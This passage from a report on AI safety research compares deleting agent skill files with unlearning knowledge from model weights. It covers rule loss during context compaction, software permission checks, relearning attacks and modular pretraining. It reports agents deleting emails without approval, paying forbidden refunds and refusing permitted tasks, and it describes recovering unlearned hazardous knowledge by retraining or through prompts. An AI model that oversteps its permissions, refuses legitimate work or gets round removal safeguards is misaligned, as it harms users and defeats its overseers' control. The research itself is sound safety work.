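If every test request has *c*(*x*) = 1, both agents pay every time, so their records and any score calculated from them are identical. Adding more permitted requests doesn't help, even if they include large refunds that a manager has already approved. Only a request with *c*(*x*) = 0 can distinguish the two agents. Zhan and colleagues call this the support gap, after "support", the statistical term for the range of cases that the evidence covers.

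A consent rule can even look harmful in tests where permission is never in doubt. It can't improve the score there, but it may lead the agent to refuse something it should have done. Gemma4 completed all 36 permitted runs without a skill and 33 with the full skill. Zhan and colleagues don't attribute this drop to the consent rules, but a program that prunes skills to raise scores would delete any rule that caused one.

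They propose that a shorter skill *S*′ should replace the original *S* only if it passes two tests for each model:

*U*(*S*′) ≥ *U*(*S*) − 10 percentage points, and *E*(*S*′) = 0.

*U* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and *E* is the number of forbidden effects in the matched cases. Keeping them separate means that a high *U* can't offset even one forbidden door opening. *E* has to be zero, not just no higher than before, because the full skill may already be unsafe, as it was with Gemma4.

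Some existing tests include requests that an agent should refuse. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses an airline benchmark in which 24 of the 50 tasks require a refusal. Such tests can catch a careless agent, but only for the rules they cover. A curator who wants to delete a rule needs a test case that breaks only that rule.

### When a summary drops the rule

Rules can also disappear while an agent is working. When a long session fills the context, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary usually keeps what the agent needs to continue the task, but it may omit a rule about how to do it.

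In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a $100 spending limit, then made a request that would break them. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. The models broke the rules 30% of the time after one compaction, and 47% of the time when they had never received the rules. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local policies but by only 6 for general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

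Restoring a rule may not fully restore the behaviour. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, which is far from the strongest current model.

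Losses like these may not show up in task scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that compacting earlier or later made little difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did on long tasks, although their summaries dropped some of the rules against cheating. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 36.8% of instructions about what not to touch, compared with 6.2% of instructions about what to build. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover much of what it is building by rereading its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

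### In the prompt or outside the model

After pruning the skills, Zhan and colleagues put the execution conditions back in two ways, both using the same facts about the household. In one, the model read the conditions as text. In the other, software checked the conditions just before the action, and the model didn't see them.

Text cut the total number of forbidden effects from 265 to 29, and nearly all of the remaining ones came from Gemma4. The software check cut the total to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok-4.6 also reached zero with text alone, but that is a weaker result because, even if the 108 runs were independent, seeing no forbidden effects would rule out only failure rates of roughly 3% or more. The software check blocks forbidden effects by design, as long as the rule and the facts are right and the agent has no other route to the device.

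Other evidence also suggests that written rules greatly reduce violations but don't prevent them all. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests meant to make it violate a policy. It did so in more than 98% of cases when it hadn't seen the policy, and in 13% to 15% when it had. When it had seen the policy, it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

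With software enforcement in the household experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 27 of 36 permitted tasks, compared with 34 with the full skill, so it failed the usefulness test. The software check never blocked a permitted action, according to logs that separately recorded what the model proposed, what the check decided and what happened to the device. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused to propose the nine missing actions. Perhaps it couldn't tell that the conditions for them were met because it no longer saw those conditions, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

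Zhan and colleagues then combined the software check with a prompt that set out responsibilities. All four models passed both tests, although GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed if it had refused once more. A stricter version of the check, which required every detail of an action to match the permission exactly, failed with two models. It blocked eight legitimate requests to export a household's presence records because the models had added an optional setting that wasn't in the permission.

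Enforcement can also make an agent more useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline agent whose tools would cancel any booking, even when the written policy forbade it. They added four software checks that read the booking and could block a change before it happened. The success rate of an old model, gpt-4o-mini, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when they repeated the experiment with three times as many runs. After a rejection, the agent received the reason and could try something else, whereas a wrongful cancellation would usually have made the task fail.

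Nearly all of that gain came from the cancellation check, which blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so the shop would need to audit its checks as well as its skills. Reddy and colleagues also found that checks added little in a retail test where the tools already blocked forbidden changes.

A check is unreliable when the agent can't see the facts it depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is restricted to managers and the human resources department, but nothing the agent can see shows this. In 60 risky cases of this kind, five models each broke company policy 54 to 59 times, although nobody was trying to trick them. A stronger model or a better-written skill can't reliably fix this without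 access to the missing facts.

### A simulated house and one real camera

Most of the evidence about pruning comes from a simulated house, where "zero forbidden effects" means that the agent caused none of the effects on a list written in advance. In one run with the combined arrangement, Qwen3.8 set a room to 24 °C in a case the researchers had labelled forbidden. This didn't count as a forbidden effect because the household's policy allowed 24 °C and only 25.5 °C was on the list. A dangerous effect missing from the list wouldn't have counted either.

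Zhan and colleagues also assume that nobody is attacking the system and that the model isn't trying to deceive it. People had to classify every clause as either guidance or an execution condition before software could enforce anything, and an error in that classification would carry over into the check.

A small demonstration with 16 recorded runs tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma4 on a real camera, connected through the home-automation software Home Assistant. Forbidden requests from both models reached the camera when they used the pruned skill. None did under software enforcement, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused to propose the action and the check blocked Gemma4's request. The demonstration confirms that the measurements work on a device, but it provides little evidence of how often such failures would happen in real homes.

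### Storing rules apart from know-how

The sensible response is to store execution conditions separately from know-how and to decide separately when to remove each. Some tools already do part of this. *SkillZip* (2026) describes a way of shortening skills that lists prohibitions, and when each applies, separately from the workflow. Wang and colleagues extracted users' rules before compaction and added them to the summary afterwards. This kept more than 90% of the rules, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average.

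Those methods protect only the wording of a rule. For anything as consequential as a payment, software should also enforce the condition. Claude Code enforces its permission rules this way, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The refund skill could be divided like this:

| Part of the skill | Where the shop would keep it | When the shop could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| How to find an order, work out the amount and write to the customer | Skill file | When the model does as well without it |
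| The refund policy and the approvals address | Reference files | When no remaining task needs them |
| The customer must have placed the order | Payments system | When the agent can no longer send refunds |
| A manager must approve refunds above $200 | Payments system, with a reminder in the agent's standing instructions | When the agent can no longer send refunds |

Suppose the shop moves to a stronger model and deletes the skill file. A customer asks for $500, and the agent tries to pay. The payments system finds no approval, rejects the payment and gives a reason. The reminder should help the agent ask a manager instead of refusing outright or promising money it can't send. Even if the agent handles the conversation badly, the $500 stays in the account.

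Dividing the skill is harder than the table suggests, because some conditions look like ordinary steps. Step 1 tells the agent to find the order and confirm that this customer placed it, but only the confirmation is a condition. Step 3, subtracting earlier refunds, looks like arithmetic but also helps enforce the limit. If the payments system checked each payment separately, an agent could send $500 as payments of $170, $170 and $160 without asking anyone. The system therefore has to add up all the refunds on an order.

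Software also can't enforce the parts of the refund policy that take judgement, such as whether a scratched blender counts as damaged. If the shop deletes the policy, the model may apply a more generous one of its own, and the payments system will accept any such refund up to $200. The shop could reduce the losses by lowering that limit or having someone review a sample of refunds.

Before deleting anything, the shop should test the agent on pairs of requests that differ in one detail, using a copy of its systems where no money moves. In one pair, both requests would be for the same $500 refund for the same customer and order, but only one would have a manager's approval on record. Another pair would differ only in who placed the order. The agent should pay only in the permitted case of each pair, both before and after the deletion.

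To stop its agent from sending refunds altogether, the shop should revoke the payment key before deleting the skill. If it deletes the skill first, the agent can still pay customers until someone revokes the key, but it no longer has the shop's instructions about when to stop. The shop should leave the rules in the payments system until nothing can send a refund through that system.

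## How well can a capability be removed from the weights?

Revoking the payment key is enough to stop refunds, but someone who worries that a model could break into networks or help make a biological weapon may want to remove the know-how it learned in training. A developer with access to the weights can either use unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities, or plan the removal before training starts.

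### Two sets of text and one objective

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous, represents what the model should lose, and the retain set, such as general biology texts, represents what it should keep.

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the loss on the forget set, the examples the model is meant to forget. Used alone, it can also destroy the model's general knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Accuracy on questions about dangerous biology fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell from 82.4% to 28.1%.

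The standard objective therefore has a second term to protect everything else. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write it as

*L* = −*L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain).

Training minimizes *L*. Because of the minus sign, this raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the retain set low. *α* sets how much the retain set counts. When *α* is zero, the method is plain gradient ascent, and if *α* is too large, the model hardly forgets anything.

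Representation-based methods target the model's activations instead of its predictions. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. The best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random direction unrelated to the text's content. For text from the retain set, RMU keeps the activations close to their original values.

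Removing a capability from the weights works well on ordinary tests. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined a 7-billion-parameter model before and after unlearning with RMU. One of the tests was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. The model's biology score fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only one point.

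### How the knowledge came back

In 2024, three studies found that a little further training could restore much of what models had supposedly forgotten, an effect called relearning. A model trained on the forgotten facts would learn them again, so each study tried to keep the answers to its test questions out of the new training data.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained a model on the Harry Potter books and then made it unlearn them. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then trained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it again gave her name, the correct answer. This kind of retraining recovered the missing names more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning.

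Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score on dangerous biology from 29.9% to 61.6% by training it on only ten examples from the retain set. They also restored the full score without changing the weights, by removing certain directions from the activations while the model ran. A model that had only learned to refuse such questions recovered in much the same way, so unlearning seemed to have hidden the knowledge more than removed it.

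Deeb and Roger set out to measure how much information remained. Their definition of complete removal is strict. Suppose *Y* is the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If *θ* is the trained weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, removal is complete only if

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights should give no clue to which year was correct.

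Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They divided facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of historical events, into five parts. They made a model unlearn all five, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For facts from the model's original training, it was at least 88% with each of the three unlearning methods they tried. (The questions were multiple choice, so a model that only guessed would also score above zero. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 88% of the knowledge survived.)

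All these attacks require training the model or interfering with its activations. Customers who rent a model usually can't do either, although Hu and colleagues point out that some companies offer further training as a service. The results therefore matter most for models whose weights anyone can download.

### Better defences in 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. A model's activations can vary in thousands of directions, but a few of these account for most of the differences between texts. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along those few directions, and further training on similar text quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction *k* that relearning reverses is about

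1 − exp(−*c* × *σ*ₖ² × *T*),

where *σ*ₖ² is how much the activations vary in that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. If the product *cσ*ₖ²*T* is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective, so that most of the change has to happen elsewhere. They combined it with two earlier techniques. One, MLP Breaking, makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the original ones. The other, CIR, filters the updates to the weights. They then repeated Deeb and Roger's attack on Llama-3.1-8B, whose original scores were 57.6% on computer security and 64.0% on biology:

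| Method | Security, after unlearning | Security, after relearning | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

With all three techniques, the biology score stayed near chance after the attack, and general knowledge was within a point of the original. This is a big improvement on 2024, and most of it came from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU barely helped.

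But the attacker in this test had only other quiz questions from the same collection. A determined person would also have papers and textbooks. Xiao and colleagues also did not test whether cleverly worded prompts could still extract the knowledge, leaving that for later work.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to mid-2026 and distinguishes three depths of unlearning. In suppression, the model stops giving the answer. In attenuation, the internal traces of the knowledge get weaker. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one that never trained on the data to be forgotten. The survey sets true forgetting as the minimum for hazardous knowledge, but found no method that reliably achieves it. A low score after one kind of attack can't establish true forgetting.

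### Why a skill is harder to unlearn than a list of facts

Most of these experiments use facts because facts are easy to separate, since learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. Skills are harder to separate because practising some subtractions helps with others. If a model that had unlearned subtraction were retrained on some subtraction problems and got better at others, nobody could tell whether the old ability had returned or the model had learned the skill again. This is partly why Deeb and Roger had to filter the WMDP questions, some of which tested skills.

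It is also hard to write a forget set for a skill. To handle a refund, a model has to find a record, subtract, compare a reason with a policy and write a polite message. Examples of refunds would contain all of these steps, but so would examples of many other jobs. Raising the loss on the refund examples could make the model worse at those jobs. A narrower forget set might leave the model able to handle refunds when the request doesn't use the word "refund".

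Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove whole skills from models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. The skills were school mathematics, Python programming and reading comprehension in seven languages. An earlier method, which deletes the neurons most important to a skill, could remove mathematics and keep programming. When it was used to remove programming and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of the neurons deleted. Li and colleagues think the two skills share neurons. When they used one of their own methods, which adjusts neurons instead of deleting them, removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also made the model much worse at one or more of the others.

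Their best method blocks requests for the unwanted skill without changing the neurons. It runs the model on examples of the skill and records the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each neuron's activation. The ranges *μ* ± *ασ* form a box with one dimension per neuron, where *α* sets the box's size. If a new request produces activations inside the box, the system stops the model and replies "Your query is not valid." In one model, a box of the right size contained the activations from nearly all the mathematics problems and none of the programming ones. For most of the skills, the method cut performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and on everything else by less than 10%.

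The method Li and colleagues call unlearning works more like a permission check. The weights don't change, so anyone who runs the model without the detector has the whole skill. They also caution that such methods can remove only what a dataset captures, and that removing one skill while keeping another that depends on it would take finer analysis. A dataset of school mathematics problems represents school mathematics fairly well, but nobody has a comparable dataset of everything involved in breaking into a network.

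### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can avoid the problem of removal by ensuring that the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ignorance lasts by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The researchers listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the stricter filter would have dropped. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' other abilities.

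The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on papers about the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards.

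O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a lot, because someone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be good training data. Even the WMDP questions and papers, a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous data, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the summaries. An agent that can search the web or read its own notes might therefore get around the filter.

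Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up anywhere. Skills probably lie between the two. A rare laboratory technique may appear in only a few hundred papers, whereas much of what a hacker does is ordinary programming and network administration. The experiments used quiz questions to test knowledge of biology, so they don't show how well filtering would work for hacking.

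### Training the knowledge into a removable part

Filtering training data misses some dangerous documents and discards many harmless ones. The resulting model also can't help legitimate researchers who need the dangerous knowledge, so a developer would have to train a second model for them. Several newer methods instead train a single model on all the data, but concentrate what it learns from the dangerous documents in a part that the developer can switch off.

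Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with a method called SGTM. Training normally computes a gradient for each piece of text, which shows how to adjust every weight to reduce the loss. SGTM reserves a small part of the network for the subject to be removed and treats each text according to its label:

1. If the text is about that subject, the whole network processes it, but the method discards the adjustments to every weight outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learns from the text.
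2. If the text is clearly about something else, the method switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to do without it.
3. If the label is missing or uncertain, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. When they retrained the model on biology, it took 92 million tokens to match a model that had never lost the subject. A model treated with RMU took 13 million, and models trained on filtered data took 85 million to 92 million. SGTM needed about 5% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

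The third rule is the most useful, because labels are never complete. In a test that removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, so a filter would have let all of it through. After the removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. This is because once the reserved part has begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts that part too.

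Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. If *h* is the input to a layer's modules, the output is

*E*₀(*h*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*).

*E*₀ is the core, which is always on. The other four are modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for a company's private code. Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text about viruses always trains the virology module but trains the core only some of the time. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, a single training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A company could give a vaccine laboratory a version with the virology module and everyone else a version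 without it.

Roland and colleagues measured how well each version predicts text on a subject, then calculated what share of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. The ideal score is 1 for subjects the model keeps and 0 for those it loses. In models with 800 million parameters, GRAM roughly matched filtering, which required training a separate model for each of the five versions compared. An unlearning method applied after training looked good at first, but a little further training mostly reversed its effect. Adapters trained on top of a finished model did about as well as GRAM, but worked less well when several were on at once.

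When half the training text had no labels, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Even 0.60 is well above 0, though much of it may reflect general command of language, which helps in predicting text on any subject. The score measures only how well the model predicts text, not whether it could still plan an attack on a network.

The method also seems to work better in larger models. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects and mostly stayed close to it on the rest. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and one result at 5 billion parameters was inconsistent with the others.

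Roland and colleagues used a weak test of recovery, retraining each model on about 0.5 million tokens from the removed subjects, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They kept this amount fixed while the original training data grew with the model, so the test was relatively weaker for larger models. They expect that more retraining would recover some of the knowledge, as it would with filtering.

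### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues designed REX for existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX copies the experts that are used more for dangerous text than for general text. During further training, dangerous text adjusts only the copies, and general text adjusts only the originals, which gradually lose the dangerous knowledge. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to remove any dangerous knowledge left in the model.

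Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on dangerous biology with the copies attached and 32.4% without them. Its general knowledge score dropped by about three points. After Jin and colleagues trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, the version without the copies scored 42.8% on dangerous biology. The same training raised the score of a model treated with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%.

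This comparison favours REX, because the researchers left the copies attached during the extra training and removed them afterwards. Any dangerous knowledge that the training revived could collect in the copies and be removed with them. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so further training would have to change the remaining weights. The comparison shows that a developer can keep improving its own model without bringing the knowledge back, but not that the public version would resist an attacker.

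Cutting out the experts doesn't always cause most of the drop in score, either. In another model, Intern-S2, it lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%, but further training tends to undo this kind of unlearning. After the instruction training, the score rose back to 55.0%.

### Can a developer treat a module like a file?

A module offers some of the control that advocates claim for skill files. The developer can switch it off immediately, switch it on again for a trusted customer, and leave most other abilities intact. It can also hold general know-how, which deleting a skill file doesn't remove. However, removing a virology module leaves whatever the core learned about viruses, so the removal is only as complete as the separation between module and core.

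But a module still consists of weights, so nobody can read it. An auditor can compare the model's behaviour with the module on and off, but the name "virology" describes only how the training text was labelled. Like the description of a downloaded skill, the name may not match what the module has learned.

Modules are also coarse. The shop can change one number in its skill file, but no one can edit a single procedure in a module. Nor can anyone separate vaccine research from weapons research if the model learned both from the same papers. Roland and colleagues warn that when two abilities overlap this much, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method. REX shows the effect on neighbouring subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in general knowledge, although they make up 15% of the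 questions.

Additions are even harder. Anyone at the shop can write a new skill in an afternoon, but with SGTM or GRAM, the developer has to choose the subjects before training begins. If a new danger becomes apparent a year later, there will be no module for it. REX can create one afterwards, but only with a suitable collection of texts and more training. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

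O'Brien and colleagues suggest a different division, with dangerous knowledge kept in files instead of the weights. A company would filter the knowledge out of the training data, put it in a database, and let the model consult the database only when working for trusted users. This would make use of a weakness they found in filtered models, which is that the models can use whatever knowledge someone supplies. People could read and correct the database, and cutting off access to it would take the knowledge away from the model, provided the filter had worked and the user had no other source.

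## How does deleting a file compare with unlearning?

O'Brien and colleagues only suggested keeping knowledge in a database, but other researchers have trained small models that do this. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, put 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia into a database, each as a short entry such as a person's date of birth. They trained the model to look these facts up but not to predict them, so the training did little to make it memorize them.

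This made it possible to compare deletion with unlearning on the same benchmark, TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Deleting an author's entries took no training. By TOFU's statistical test, the model then answered questions about the deleted authors much like a model that had never seen them, and it kept its other knowledge. The unlearning method, NPO, trains a model to make its old answers less likely, but it also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports the same contrast for a newer design.

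These are the best conditions for deletion. The largest model Zhao and colleagues trained had 382 million parameters, and they had kept the facts out of its weights from the start. People usually give a skill file to a much larger model whose weights already contain a lot of information about the subject.

### The two methods side by side

| Criterion | Deleting a skill file | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
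| Precision | Exact about the text, but not about the ability | Aims at the ability, but example texts have to define it |
| Cost and speed | Seconds, plus a search for copies | A training run, plus the work of collecting texts |
| Side effects | Can remove rules along with know-how | Can damage related or general knowledge |
| Checking success | Confirm that the copies are gone, then test the agent | Test the model, then try to bring the knowledge back |
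| Who can undo it | Anyone with a copy | Anyone who can retrain the model or supply the knowledge |
| What it leaves untouched | Weights, tools and other people's copies | Files, memories, tools and earlier versions of the model |

The shop can delete the $200 limit and keep every other line of its refund skill, but how much ability the agent loses depends on what the model already knows. Unlearning targets the ability itself, but can't remove it cleanly.

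The side effects of unlearning are the strongest argument for deletion. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, applied three unlearning methods to two 8-billion-parameter models that had learned about the TOFU authors. They scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. KL minimization, which caused the most forgetting, raises the loss on the forget set while penalizing changes to the model's other predictions. In Qwen3-8B it lowered the score on the authors to be forgotten from 43.6% to 16.8%, but the score on all the other authors fell almost as far, from 43.4% to 19.1%, so most of the apparent forgetting was general damage. In Llama-3.1-8B the same method lowered the score on the authors to be forgotten only from 49.8% to 47.9%.

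Deleting a file can't harm the weights. The shop can keep rules such as requiring the manager's approval by moving them into the payments system before deleting the file.

Unlearning doesn't have to take much compute. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent 0.82 hours unlearning facts from a 4-billion-parameter model on a server with four consumer graphics cards. It is harder to get access to the weights and to put together good forget and retain sets.

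A deleted file is easier to check than unlearning, up to a point. Anyone can see that a folder is empty, but that shows only that the text is gone. Both methods still need tests of what the agent can do, and those tests have to be repeated after later changes to the system. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined nine studies of removal in detail. None fully tested whether the removal lasted through such changes, and only three tested it in part.

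Deletion is also easier to reverse, which is useful if a developer deleted the wrong skill but a problem if the skill was meant to be removed permanently. Reversing unlearning takes either a copy of the old weights or further training, though sometimes only a little. Xu and colleagues add that comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning can expose what the developer removed. The developer should therefore keep the old version private. If the old weights are already public, people can keep using them, as they can with a published skill.

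### When is the ability gone?

Suppose an agent has a skill file that explains a task well enough for its model to carry it out. The file may be present or deleted, and the weights may or may not hold the same know-how:

| | Know-how in the weights | Know-how not in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| File present | The agent can do the task and may not need the file | The agent can do the task by reading the file |
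| File deleted | The agent can still do the task | The agent can't do the task, unless it gets the know-how elsewhere |

Deleting the file moves the agent down one row, and successful unlearning moves it one column to the right. The ability is gone only in the bottom right cell, so an agent that starts in the top left needs both methods. Even then, a search tool, a user's message or a leftover copy could supply what is missing. Xu and colleagues call it "split forgetting" when removal succeeds in one place but the information survives in another.

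Lin and colleagues express the same idea as a maximum. If *S*(*c*, *a*) is the average share of the removed knowledge that an agent recovers through route *c* with strategy *a*, then its recoverability is

*R* = max *S*(*c*, *a*),

taken over every permitted route and strategy. Lowering *S* for the weights does nothing to *R* if memory or a tool gives a higher score.

The best test of the bottom right cell is *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026), which examined a model of the kind that Zhao and colleagues had trained. Raeesi and Roed deleted facts from the model's database, including versions under other names, and then asked the model about them with the lookup on and off. With the lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests, so its weights held almost none of the deleted facts.

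With the lookup on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of tests using the original database and in 13.6% of tests using databases that the researchers had filled with near-duplicates. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for the seat of its government could still supply "Washington, D.C." Before the deletion, the model had answered only about 33% of the questions in the near-duplicate tests correctly, so it still gave about two-fifths as many correct answers as before.

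A skill library could easily have the same problem. If the shop deletes its refund skill but keeps one for exchanges, the agent may find most of the same steps there.

Deleted text can also survive in summaries. Xu and colleagues describe an audit that planted secret strings in 50 chat histories and then deleted the original records. In the worst case, questioning the agent still extracted about a fifth of the strings, because its summaries contained them. Rewriting the summaries halved that figure, and deleting everything derived from the records cut it to zero. Attackers used the same kind of residue to bring back deleted skills in the OBLIVION tests.

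### Supplying the knowledge again

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't keep an agent in the bottom right cell. By perfect unlearning they mean a model that never trained on the unwanted material at all. Language models can learn from text in their context, so anyone who has the missing knowledge can put it in a prompt. If *M* is the original model, *M*′ the model after unlearning and *x* a request about the removed subject, then with a suitable prompt

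*M*(*x*) ≈ *M*′(prompt + *x*).

In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it needs "big" and "striped" to recognize a zebra. One sentence defining a tiger as a big striped cat is enough to restore the concept. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" too, but then the model would no longer recognize zebras.

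Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models that behaved as the argument predicts. The models answered questions about dangerous biology well when given a relevant summary. A skill file also puts relevant information in the prompt, so if someone reinstalls a file on a dangerous subject, the model can use the procedure again, even if the developer had thoroughly removed it from the weights.

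How much this matters depends on how much the user has to supply. Someone who must write out a whole procedure already has the dangerous knowledge, and mainly gains an agent to carry it out. If one sentence is enough, unlearning has achieved very little. Shumailov and colleagues don't measure where real dangers fall between these extremes. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. That seems right, but unlearning still has some value, because an attacker who has to find the missing knowledge first is worse off than one who can ask the model for it.

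Some developers want a model to use information that a user supplies, even if the model has unlearned it. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, consider material such as personal records and copyrighted books, which a model shouldn't recall by itself but may use when a user provides it. They applied six unlearning methods to two models, then asked about the authors the models were meant to forget, using prompts that contained the answers.

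After unlearning, the models often failed to answer questions even when the prompt contained the answer. One prompt asked where an author grew up and included a passage naming Karachi. Gemma-2B-IT answered Tokyo after unlearning with NPO, and produced a string of "sb sb sb" after unlearning with RMU. Across all such questions, an AI judge gave the RMU version a score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

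Peng and colleagues fixed this by adding a third term to the unlearning objective. When the prompt contains the facts, the term keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before unlearning. The RMU version's score rose from 0 to 0.99 with the facts in the prompt, but only from 0 to 0.01 without them.

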